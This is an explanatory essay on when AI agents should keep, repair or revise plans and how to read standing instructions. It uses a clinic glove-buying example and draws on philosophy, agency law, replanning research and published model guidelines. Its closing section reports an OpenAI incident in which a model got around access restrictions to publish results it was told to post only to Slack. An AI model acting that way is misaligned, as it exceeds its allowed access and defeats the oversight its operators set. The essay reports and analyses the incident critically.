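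Suppose in May the shelf holds 190 boxes, no order is on its way, and a new supplier emails an offer of gloves at $4.80 a box with delivery in nine days. The usual supplier charges $6 and delivers in five days. The new price and delivery time are both in the email, so the agent can easily compare the two suppliers. If the threshold for price is $1 a box, the saving of $1.20 triggers the override.

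When the agent deliberates, it finds that the offer doesn't suit this order. The clinic would use 90 boxes in the nine days before delivery, leaving 100 on the shelf, and the manager wants at least 140. The agent should order from the usual supplier today, just as the Tileworld agent should stay with its 12-point hole. The new supplier might still suit later orders if the agent placed them when stock fell to 230 boxes, and the clinic would then save $360 on a month's supply.

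So far the rule works as Cariani intends, but it could miss a supplier that was 90 cents cheaper, delivered a day sooner and accepted returns, if none of these advantages crossed its own threshold. Cariani can add a determinant that combines several others, as he does for the agent that needs a certain number of points, but each such addition makes the override more like deliberation. The rule also gives sellers an easy way to get the agent's attention, because a price in an email takes little effort to write or read, whereas finding out whether the gloves tear takes work.

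The agent chose its usual supplier, but the manager's supplier clause requires it to ask before using a new one. Cariani's override treats conflicts with either decision the same way. It would let the agent consider ordering from the new supplier, and $360 a month might then outweigh the clause. An agent that works for somebody else should have an override that reopens only its own choices. It can still respond to the offer by asking the manager whether she wants to approve the supplier. Asking her conflicts with nothing in the plan, so this option passes the compatibility filter without an override.

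### A model that rereads everything

In the 1988 architecture, the agent spends no more time on an option once the filter rejects it. Language-model agents don't normally have such a filter. The salesman's email is in the context with the plan, and the model generates its next action from both. The model keeps to an earlier choice only if the text recording that choice leads it to do so.

An agent can read its plan at every step without reconsidering it. A model that reads "buy from the usual supplier" may fill in the order form at once, or it may first write 500 words comparing suppliers. Only the comparison reopens the question, and it takes extra time and money. Repeating a plan every few steps, which helped Liu and colleagues' coding agents, doesn't reopen the question either.

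In Bratman and colleagues' architecture, a new option can replace an intention only after deliberation. A language-model agent, however, might read the salesman's email and order from the new supplier without writing any comparison, changing its plan without visibly reconsidering it. An override that controls when the model deliberates would not prevent this failure.

Reopening every question could also lead to worse choices, even if it used no extra resources. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyses step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks whichever action looks best at the moment. On two question-answering benchmarks, accuracy fell rapidly under this policy as the questions required planning further ahead, and more slowly when the system looked ahead to where each action would lead. If the purchasing agent worked out its March plan by looking ahead, replacing it each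 morning with whatever looks best that day may well make things worse.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested how often a language model should make a new plan. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. The model searched a partly visible graph and played Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Across 100 runs in each environment, planning at some intermediate frequency clearly did better than planning at every step or never.

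In their account, a new plan is worth making if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of generating the text, the delay, and the instability that replanning causes. An agent that keeps changing its plan may double back or switch between subgoals without completing any of them. They represent this instability as

k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, replanning at every step costs 0.4k, and replanning at every eighth step costs 0.05k. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem. The researchers did not calculate this cost during training, though they used backtracking in the graph as an indirect measure of it.

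Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. At each step it could write a new plan followed by an action, or just an action, in which case the old plan stayed in its context. The same model therefore decides whether to replan and writes the new plan, with no separate override that uses less compute. It learned first from example runs and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for longer plans. The trained agents reached complex goals in Crafter more consistently than agents trained without plans.

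People could then write plans for these agents that got the agents to do things they could not do alone, including collecting diamonds. Learning from examples was not enough to produce this effect. The result suggests that training an agent to keep to its own plans can also make it better at keeping to somebody else's. But both models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The games also paused while the agent planned, so the experiments do not show what harm delay would do.

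### What should prompt a new plan

Planning every few steps has the weakness Cariani finds in Kinny and Georgeff's clock. Both respond to the passage of time, whether or not anything relevant has changed. Many agents instead make a complete plan and replan only when something goes wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a study of this method on well-defined tasks that involved retrieving data with tools. The method was as accurate as reasoning afresh before every action, and the model read or generated only a third to a half as much text.

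In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues examined what agents should assume when they plan. Aggressive agents guessed any facts they couldn't see, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when the environment rejected an action. Conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. In one task, the agents had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected.

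Both kinds of agent found the coin about equally often, but the aggressive ones had far more failed attempts. When the researchers gave the aggressive agents accurate statistics, for example that one room lay to the west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the conservative agents. Without the statistics, they needed only slightly fewer. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% difference reflects the extra information as well as the difference in commitment. Huang and colleagues also found that models treated the probabilities almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

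A rejected action is a clear signal to replan. An agent that tries to walk west through a wall gets an error message and learns that its assumption was false. The purchasing agent will often get no such message. If delivery times rise from five days to eight, the supplier still accepts the order and the harness records a success, so the agent could go on ordering too late for weeks.

Nowaczyk recommends that the software around the model monitor whether the conditions behind a plan still hold, and that explicit rules specify which signals reopen it. For the clinic, the software could compare each delivery time with the expected five days and each price with $6.66, and prompt the model for a new plan when either exceeds its limit. These checks take almost no computation, so they meet Bratman and colleagues' condition that an override require less computation than deliberation. They also work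 if the model doesn't notice the change.

Monitors cover only the assumptions that someone listed. If the supplier writes in April that it will stop selling gloves in June, its prices and deliveries stay normal, so no monitor is triggered. A scheduled review would prompt the model to consider how that letter affects its plan. Since the clinic's circumstances change slowly, a weekly review is probably enough. Each review is also a chance to replace a good arrangement with a worse one, and weekly reviews create about 17 such chances over the whole deployment, compared with 122 for daily reviews.

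## Changing a plan without losing its goal

An agent that finds a fault in its plan must then decide how much to change. Suppose the usual supplier writes on 1 May that a box of gloves now costs $7 instead of $6. The agent should change its belief about the price, and the letter is enough to justify that. It might also change its means by buying from another approved supplier. It might drop a subgoal, such as getting 50 boxes delivered this week. Or it might change the goal the manager gave it by deciding that ten days' supply of gloves is plenty.

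Evidence alone can justify changing a belief. It can justify changing a means or subgoal only because the agent still has the larger goal they serve. If a supplier closes, for example, the agent has reason to find another because it still has the goal of keeping gloves in stock. Evidence usually can't justify changing the instructed goal itself. A higher price may well be a reason for the clinic to hold fewer gloves, but the manager never asked the agent to judge how much a reserve is worth at $7 a box. News that a goal is achieved or impossible can end it, but doesn't supply a new one. The main exception is news about what the manager now wants.

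### Agents that choose their own goals

Some researchers deliberately build agents that change their goals. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) describes this work and says such agents are useful when the human operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation. An underwater vehicle that may lose contact for weeks meets both conditions.

In the simplest model Aha describes, the agent compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and chooses which of its pending goals to pursue. A vehicle that moves more slowly than expected might infer that it has caught a fishing net and adopt the goal of getting free before it resumes its survey.

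A fuller model, the Goal Lifecycle, gives the agent more choices after a surprise. It can carry on, repair the plan, generate other ways to reach the goal, defer the goal, reformulate it or drop it. The purchasing agent can safely use all of these on goals it set itself, such as a particular order. It should not use all of them on the manager's clauses without asking her, since she normally answers her email.

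### Repair or a fresh start

Plan repair changes an existing plan until it works again, keeping as much of the original as possible. Planning from scratch ignores the old plan and starts from the current situation and the goal.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, tell the story of Bobby, a household robot. Its owner asks it to buy ingredients at 2 pm and cook dinner at 6. At noon the owner's partner asks it to clean the house thoroughly, which takes three hours. Bobby starts cleaning at once, misses the shopping, and nobody gets dinner. This version of Bobby can schedule tasks but can't reschedule them. If the shopping takes an hour, a small repair would be enough: shop at 2, clean from 3 to 6, then cook.

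A planner starting afresh might find that schedule too, or it might move the shopping to noon and the cleaning to 3. The two schedules are equally good if its only requirements are a clean house and a cooked dinner. But a neighbour may have arranged to meet Bobby at the shop at 2. Other people make their own plans around an agent's plan, as Bratman's wife did around his flight. A fresh planner takes account of their arrangements only if someone lists them as constraints. Repair tends to preserve even the unlisted ones because it leaves most steps where they were, though the step that has to move may be the one somebody was relying on.

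Repairing a plan also preserves its faults. An agent that has always bought from one supplier may keep adjusting the size of its orders when it should be looking for another supplier.

Repairing a plan is not always less work than making a new one. Planning from scratch amounts to repairing an empty plan, so a method that could quickly repair any plan could also quickly make any plan. Requiring the agent to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder still, because the agent must find a plan that works and also establish that no other working plan keeps more. These are worst cases, however. When one step fails and the rest don't depend on it, the agent may need to repair only that step.

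Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, compared restarting with reusing still-valid results on 1,080 simulated travel-planning problems in which the user changed the request partway through. On the benchmark's scale for tool-call cost, restarting averaged 119.15 and reuse averaged 67.95, which is 43% lower. The figure for reuse assumes the agent can tell exactly which results are still valid.

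Neither method can undo what the agent has already done. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which an agent submitted an exchange and the customer then asked to return the item instead. The shop's system refused the return because the order had changed. In another run, with a different agent, the customer asked before the exchange went through, and the return succeeded. The example shows that the same request can come too late, but not that the second agent was better, because the conversations differed.

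### Why beliefs and intentions change together

Logicians had already studied a similar problem about beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard postulates for belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. The guiding idea is minimal change, which means accepting the new information, remaining consistent, and giving up no more than that requires. Suppose the agent believes that the supplier always delivers in five days and that an order left on Monday, but no boxes come on Saturday. It has to give up at least one of those beliefs, but it has no reason to give up its belief about the price. Minimal change doesn't determine which of the two beliefs should go, so the agent also needs some ranking of how firmly it holds them.

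The same idea applies to plans. An agent should drop the steps that the news undermines and keep the rest. But it can't revise its intentions by checking each one separately against its beliefs. In van Zee and colleagues' main example, Bobby wants to buy food in the morning and cleaning equipment in the afternoon, and has enough money for only one of them. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, Bobby believes

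◇do(food)₀ ∧ ◇do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇(do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁).

Here ◇ means "it is possible that", and the subscripts are times. Bobby can buy food at time 0 or equipment at time 1, but not both. Each intention would pass the check on its own, so Van Zee and colleagues require an agent to believe that it can carry out all its intended actions together.

They also distinguish weak beliefs, which depend on what Bobby intends, from strong beliefs, such as how much money it has, which don't. If Bobby intends to buy food, it believes that it will have food this afternoon, so it may plan to cook. If it then learns that the money has gone, it must drop the intention to buy food, therefore the belief that it will have food, and therefore the intention to cook. If it updated only its belief about the money, it would still go to the kitchen at cooking time.

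New facts can force an agent to change its intentions, but a new intention may displace only other intentions and the weak beliefs that rest on them. Wanting to buy both things does not entitle Bobby to conclude that it has more money.

Consistency is still a low standard for a revised plan. Van Zee and colleagues let an agent intend an action as long as it doesn't believe that the action's preconditions will fail. This usefully lets Bobby plan a dinner before knowing whether the guests will come. But if Bobby could make both purchases only by robbing a bank between the two shopping trips, their logic could imply that he will rob it, a difficulty they acknowledge. Whatever chooses the repair must therefore be able to reject a plan that is consistent but unacceptable.

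The link between belief and intention also matters for actions that an agent has prepared in advance. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a chat system that is told about a user's interview and schedules a good-luck message for the next morning. If the user then writes that the interview is cancelled, a simple timer would still send the message. Yang's design checks every scheduled message against the latest context before sending it, and can also schedule a decision without fixing any wording. For its June report, the purchasing agent could likewise put "decide what to send" in the diary for 15 June and check that morning whether head office has taken over the job.

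### Comparing plans

Several revised plans may be consistent and acceptable. The obvious way to choose is by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that an agent can't choose plans singly in this way. (This is the philosopher John Pollock, not the Pollack of Tileworld.)

His example is an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivery to office 1 is worth 10 and delivery to office 2 is worth 8. The robot should apparently choose office 1. But a plan to deliver to office 2 and then recharge the battery, which is worth another 5, has a value of 13. This plan competes with the first because only one office needs the document. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15, but delivering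 to office 2 and doing enough other errands is worth even more. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competitor has a higher value, it will hardly ever be able to adopt one.

A plan that combines recharging with the delivery should still count, even though the two are unrelated. Pollock gives the example of a truck that can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, but may damage its springs. Making two trips would be better, but that plan also combines two separate errands, so a rule against such combinations would exclude the better plan.

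An agent could in principle compare plans that cover its whole future, because extra errands can't be added to them. Pollock calls these universal plans and thinks no real agent could make one. An agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

His alternative is to evaluate changes to a master plan, which combines all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan and MΔC is the result of making change C to it, the marginal expected value of the change is

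MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M).

The agent may make the change if this number is positive. A change can add plans, delete them or both. For example, a robot truck that finds cheaper fuel should add the new stop and delete the old one, since it can fill its tank only once. Recharging no longer distorts the choice between offices, because the robot can add recharging to the master plan whichever office it chooses.

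Pollock also argues for repairing plans. If every new problem required a new master plan, he says, he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich for lunch. An agent therefore improves its master plan piece by piece, without having to find the best one. By default it assumes a new plan will add its full value to the old ones, and it looks for interactions that would make this false.

Finding those interactions is the weak point, and Pollock concedes that it is not yet known whether an agent can find them efficiently. At the clinic, for example, two orders may each be within the spending limit but exceed it together. An agent that works for someone else also needs a filter like Bratman's, because under Pollock's rule alone it could exceed the manager's limit if an order were useful enough.

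### Gloves at $7 a box

The clinic uses 300 boxes in 30 days. At $7 each they cost $2,100, and the manager's limit is $2,000. The stock clause and the spending clause therefore conflict, but not immediately. The agent has been ordering 50 boxes every five days, and the price of each order has risen from $300 to $350. If it places the first $350 order on 1 May, the 30-day total will reach exactly $2,000 with the fourth order on 16 May. The fifth, on 21 May, would bring it to $2,050.

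An agent that checks only its next order will notice nothing for 20 days. One that works out the coming month when the letter arrives can start looking for a solution on 1 May. Its main options are these:

| Repair | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Go on ordering 50 boxes every five days | The 14-day supply | The spending limit, by $50 on 21 May and $100 from 26 May |
| Buy only what the limit allows | The spending limit | The 14-day supply; stock falls to 125 boxes before most June deliveries and to 117 on 30 June |
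| Use another approved supplier at $6.66 or less | Both | Only the agent's own choice of supplier |
| Ask the manager to approve a cheaper supplier | Both, if she agrees in time | Some of her time, and a supplier whose habits the agent knows |
| Ask the manager which clause to relax | Whichever she chooses | The other, by her decision |

The agent should try the third option first, because it changes only the means and needs nobody's permission. If no approved supplier is cheap enough, the agent has to write to the manager.

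Minimal change doesn't settle which clause should give way, because each of the first two repairs gives up one clause and keeps the other. Comparing the sizes of the breaches doesn't help much either. An extra $100 is 5% of the limit, and a shelf of 117 boxes is about 16% below the required level, but those percentages measure different things. The $100 may matter more if the clinic's account is nearly empty, and the gloves may matter more during a flu outbreak. Her purpose in writing the clauses might help to decide between them. The agent could also do something like the bank robbery, such as asking the supplier to bill another department, which would satisfy both clauses on paper.

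*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of how agents deal with their users, sets the standard the clinic would want. An agent that finds part of its task impossible should say so and either ask for a revised goal or propose alternatives, rather than fail silently or make an arbitrary choice. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants a larger shirt that is out of stock.

The agent also has to act while it waits for an answer. On 21 May it can buy 42 boxes for $294 and stay within the limit. Stock then stays at 140 or above until 31 May, so an answer by about the 25th would leave time for another order to arrive. This purchase satisfies both clauses for ten more days and leaves every other option open.

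### When the user changes the request

If the manager replies that 12 days' supply is enough, the agent has to fit the new requirement into work already under way. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 tasks on websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite each task as an incomplete or mistaken request, followed by a message that fixed it by adding, correcting or removing a requirement. The message normally arrived after 60% of the number of steps the agent took when it got no such message.

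Opus was also one of the six models they tested, and it did best. When the message added a requirement, Opus completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3 reached only about 23%. Most successes at any level came within the first ten actions, so extra actions did little for agents that had not adapted by then.

Zou and colleagues didn't count how many completed steps each agent reused, but the number of actions gives some indication. On the 21 tasks that Opus completed both with and without the added requirement, it took an average of 1.86 fewer actions with the requirement. An agent that had started again would probably have taken more. Agents often did extra work and still failed. On tasks where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the message, it generated about 2,600 more tokens (units of text) on average with the message.

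An agent can acknowledge a new request without updating the work that depended on the old one. In one failure, an agent was comparing the times to walk and to drive to a university when the user specified a starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

Agents that received up to three messages generally did better with each one. This is weak evidence of how they cope with a user who keeps changing her mind, because every message supplied information that the task required. By design, none of the messages made earlier progress worthless, whereas a real change of mind often does. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second, which Zou and colleagues interpret as later updates interfering with earlier ones. But the drop, from 21.21% to 20.61%, is a difference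 of one task in 165.

Chowdhury studied what an agent can salvage when a user changes a request. The agent must keep, patch or discard each stored result. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, kept those in the city centre, and then kept the ones with good ratings. If the user now asks for reviews as well, all three results are still useful. If the user would rather be near the airport, the original search is still useful, but both shorter lists are out of date. A model that checks only the ratings step may keep its list of well-rated city-centre hotels, because the ratings requirement hasn't changed. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on each step's own requirement can always avoid out-of-date results without sometimes discarding good ones.

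In the travel-planning problems, an agent that kept every earlier result was right in only 67% of cases. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each result separately, it never kept an out-of-date one, but it discarded so many others that it achieved only 44% of the possible savings from reusing results. It did much better when it only had to identify what kind of change the user had made, and ordinary code then worked out which results depended on it. This method achieved 90% of the possible savings even when the user described the change indirectly. In a separate artificial test with more complicated dependencies, it achieved all of the possible savings with each of three models. The code can identify the affected results only if the agent has recorded which requirement each step depended on.

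The text the model read after the change also affected the pass rate. In 120 runs with GPT-5, an agent that kept its completed work and its full message history passed 11% of the time, the same as one that restarted. When the harness kept the work but replaced the history with a statement of what was done and what remained, the pass rate rose to 52%. Perhaps the old request in the history kept influencing the model.

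Chowdhury wrote the changes from templates or had a model paraphrase them, so real users' changes may be harder to follow. The method also depends on the agent being able to discard a result without consequences, which is true of a list of hotels but not of a paid booking.

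## What the instruction asks for in circumstances it did not foresee

Circumstances often change without anyone giving the agent a new instruction. The clinic's manager may never have considered what to do if gloves cost $7 a box, or in an epidemic, but the agent still has to decide what to order.

### Words, purpose and present wishes

An agent can try to follow an old instruction's words, serve the purpose behind them, or do what the principal would tell it to do now. On most mornings all three lead to the same order, but they may lead to different orders when the price is $7 a box.

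From about the end of May the agent can't keep both the 14-day reserve and the spending limit, and the instruction doesn't rank them. The reserve is presumably there so that no patient misses treatment for lack of gloves. Even if stock fell to 117 boxes, the lowest figure in the earlier calculation, it would last more than 11 days, and a delivery takes five. Given that purpose, the agent should probably let the stock fall a little. But if the clinic received a grant in April, the manager might now raise the limit instead.

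Suppose instead that the price stays at $6, and on 11 May an epidemic doubles glove use to 20 boxes a day. The shelf holds 190 boxes, nothing is on its way, and the agent has spent $1,500 in the current 30-day period. Fourteen days' supply is now 280 boxes. To have that many when the next delivery arrives, the agent must order 190 boxes for $1,140, which would bring its spending to $2,640. The words conflict again, but this time the purpose of the reserve is a reason to buy. The manager would probably agree, unless she has cancelled routine appointments or the health authority has promised her free gloves.

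The spending limit also has a purpose, which the agent may not know. If the manager set it to keep money for wages, spending an extra $640 could do harm. If she set it to stop a faulty agent from emptying the account, a justified order would do no harm, but a faulty agent would also think its order was justified.

The manager may not yet have a preference for the agent to discover. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap in what a user has told a system. The user may not mind how the system settles a detail, may have an answer in mind that she hasn't conveyed, or may care about the detail but not yet have an answer. The manager doesn't mind which approved supplier the agent uses. She may well know whether boxes on a lorry count as supply. But she may have no view on which clause should give way at $7 until somebody asks her, in which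 case the agent can't find the right answer by guessing what she wants.

### Reasons the agent may not act on

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an order gives its recipient both a reason to obey and an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, a commander orders a soldier to take and use a tradesman's van, and a friend argues that the soldier should disobey. The soldier accepts that the friend may be right, but thinks that this is not for him to decide. He would still refuse an order to commit an atrocity, so an order excludes only some of the reasons against obeying it.

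If the clinic's $2,000 spending limit is exclusionary, the agent may not exceed it on the grounds of a shortage, a discount, a forecast of higher prices, or its own opinion that the limit is too low. If the limit were merely a weighty reason, a severe enough shortage would outweigh it. An exclusionary limit still lets the agent consider reasons to spend less and evidence about what the limit means, such as whether it includes delivery charges.

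Raz's exclusion bars the agent from acting on a reason, but the agent may still think about it. The agent may therefore work out that another $640 would restore the reserve, and may send the manager the calculation. Bratman's filter, by contrast, is meant to save the agent from thinking about excluded options at all.

Raz's account of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), helps explain why the manager's limit should exclude these reasons. He held that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgement. The manager knows about wages and rent, while the agent mostly knows about gloves. She also can't check every order, and a fixed limit caps the cost of the agent's mistakes.

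The limit was never meant to apply to some emergencies. Suppose the agent has spent $1,999, a sensor reports a fire in the storeroom, and the only way to warn the staff is a text message that costs $2. Nobody who sets a budget for gloves means to forbid that message. The epidemic is different because it makes the very purchases that the limit controls more urgent.

An instruction can also contain an obvious mistake. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction and the total has none, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. A much larger error may be invisible until someone adds the numbers again. If the manager had typed a limit of $20, the agent could see the mistake at once, because $20 buys only three boxes. To tell whether $2,000 is too low in an epidemic, it would have to redo her assessment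 of the clinic's needs. Even when a mistake is clear, the agent has reason to ask her for the right figure, because it can't infer that figure from the mistake.

Critics of Raz doubt that orders ever exclude reasons, because a strong enough reason seems to count regardless of the order. That objection is hard to dismiss for a person in an emergency, but it is weaker for the purchasing agent. If the agent may exceed its limit whenever the need is strong enough, it will also exceed the limit whenever it badly overestimates the need, which is one of the errors the limit is there to contain.

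### What a reasonable agent would understand

Courts have had to decide how far an old instruction reaches, because someone has to bear the loss when an agent goes further than the principal wanted. Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency* (2025) reprints section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the main American summary of the rules. Under that section, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act".

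An agent that acts on 21 May must therefore interpret an instruction given on 1 March using what it knows on 21 May. If it knows what the principal meant by a phrase, it must use that meaning. Otherwise it must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would. Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also requires the agent to believe reasonably, when it acts, that the principal wants the act. That belief must accord with what the principal has conveyed to the agent, so the agent's own guess that the manager would now waive her limit does not give it authority to exceed that limit.

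Open Casebook's simplest example is an agent who has to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the way but may not sell a house. Courts drew finer distinctions in two cases about arbitration clauses, which require people to settle disputes outside court. In one, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed such a clause in a hospital admission form. Hospital admission was not part of that work, and the court held that he lacked authority to sign. The other case appears in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018). Homeowners hired roofers, who opened packages of shingles printed with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause. Opening the packages was part of fixing the roof, and the court held that the clause bound the homeowners.

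With gloves at $7 a box, the clinic's usual supplier might offer to restore the old price if the agent signs a two-year contract. Signing would satisfy every clause the manager wrote and serve the purpose of both the reserve and the limit. But it would probably exceed the agent's authority, because a two-year commitment is hardly incidental to four months of buying gloves.

The common law also allows some agents to go beyond their instructions in an emergency if they could not have reached the principal first. In *Springer v Great Western Railway*, an English case reported in 1921, bad weather and a strike delayed a consignment of tomatoes. The railway sold them locally because they were spoiling. The court found the railway liable because it could have contacted the owner and didn't.

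These rules apply to software only by analogy, because an agent in the Restatement consents to act and owes duties to the principal. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that AI systems are not legal persons and that the law should attribute their conduct to human principals. The clinic therefore can't rely on the law to punish its agent for overspending. It may even have to pay for the gloves, because under the Restatement's rule of apparent authority, an order can bind the clinic if the clinic's own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to place it.

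### Orders that say why

Armies have long needed subordinates to act sensibly when they cannot reach headquarters. The US Army's approach, called mission command, descends partly from the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*. A commander states the task and its purpose, and subordinates choose most of the means.

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until six o'clock so that a retreating column can cross. By three, the whole column has crossed at a ford downstream. An order that said only "hold the bridge until six" would keep her there for three more hours. Because she knows the purpose, she can see that holding the bridge no longer serves it, report this, and ask for new orders or, if she can't reach anyone, move to where she is more useful. If the enemy instead approached the ford while the column was still crossing, she could send some of her soldiers there.

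Some limits still apply even when she knows the purpose. If her orders forbid her to fire beyond a certain line, she has to obey even when a target beyond the line threatens the column, because another unit may be there. She may not be able to see that unit, just as the purchasing agent can't see the clinic's wage bill.

The manager could have written her instruction in the same way: "Keep 14 days' supply, so that we never cancel an appointment for lack of gloves. Spend no more than $2,000 in any 30 days, because the same account pays wages. If you can't do both, keep to the spending limit and tell me at once." With this instruction, the agent would know what to do at $7. In the epidemic, it would have to stay within the limit even though buying more would serve the purpose of the reserve.

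Stating the purpose without the limits would be riskier. An agent told only to prevent cancelled appointments might pay any price for gloves, or persuade the receptionist to book fewer patients. Military subordinates can also infer a great deal from a short statement of purpose because they share years of training with their commanders. A language model is trained on much more text than any lieutenant has read, but it may have no information about this clinic.

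### Whose later words count

The manager can change her own instruction, but other people also write to the agent. A supplier may claim to have the clinic's approval, or the receptionist may ask for 400 boxes. The agent therefore needs a ranking of the people and texts that can instruct it, and model developers publish documents that provide one.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, explains that the company wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models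 to pursue that goal on their own initiative. This resembles Raz's exclusion, because a model's view of what would benefit humanity is not a reason for it to disregard a legitimate instruction.

The Spec also rejects strict literalism. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may predict what a user would decide on reflection and raise the matter with him, but it may not treat its prediction as his decision.

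One of the Spec's examples closely resembles the clinic's spending limit. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model that books a business trip must first propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within both, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives the fee only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

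The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users. The ranking is not strict, since users have some protections that operators can't remove. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and look for the goals behind them. If it can't complete a task within its limits, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard.

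thezvi sees a widening contrast between the two documents: the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. For the purchasing agent at $7 a box, both seem to recommend staying within the limit and asking. They might differ more in a case that neither anticipates, where a rule is easier to predict and good character may cope better with something new. But neither document shows how a model will behave. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

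Under the Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same level. A user who has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse can still order a lava cake if he confirms that he wants an exception. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly. At the clinic, if the agent treats the receptionist and the manager as users of equal rank, the receptionist's request for 400 boxes could override the manager's limit because it came later. Whoever writes the deployment instruction should therefore state who may change each clause.

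If the manager emails the agent, her message may reach the model as the result of a tool that reads the inbox. Both companies tell their models to treat text from such sources as information rather than as instructions, because anyone can send an email. The clinic's harness needs to verify that a message came from her and mark it as an instruction, or the agent may rightly hesitate to follow it.

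Circumstances can also narrow an agent's authority without a new written instruction. Under the Restatement, that authority ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. Events can make new steps incidental to the task, such as paying a courier when the supplier's van breaks down, but they don't raise a limit the agent already understands.

The manager's silence doesn't raise the limit either. Suppose the agent writes, "Unless I hear otherwise by Friday, I will exceed the limit," and hears nothing. She may agree, but she may also be on holiday. She deployed the agent so that she wouldn't have to keep writing to it, so it should expect silence whether or not she approves. Silence can mean more when a person clearly knows what is happening and would normally object. If the manager had reviewed three orders from a new supplier and paid for them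 without comment, a human buyer might reasonably infer that she had accepted that supplier, but he couldn't infer that she accepted other new suppliers.

### Told to post only to Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that went beyond what it was allowed to do in pursuing its task. The company was testing an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit results to a public code repository. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to block outside access and then posting its result publicly.

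The contest page's instructions for submitting entries had less authority than OpenAI's instruction, so they couldn't permit this model to do what OpenAI had forbidden. Letting an inferred purpose override an explicit "only" is also dangerous, because publishing the result might seem to serve the purpose of entering a contest. This account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't explain why the model chose as it did. It does say that earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the same obstacle, so their limited persistence had kept them within bounds.

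OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It then added training, gave users a better view of long sessions, and introduced a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can pause it for the user to review. Checking single actions hadn't been enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could produce a result nobody would have approved.

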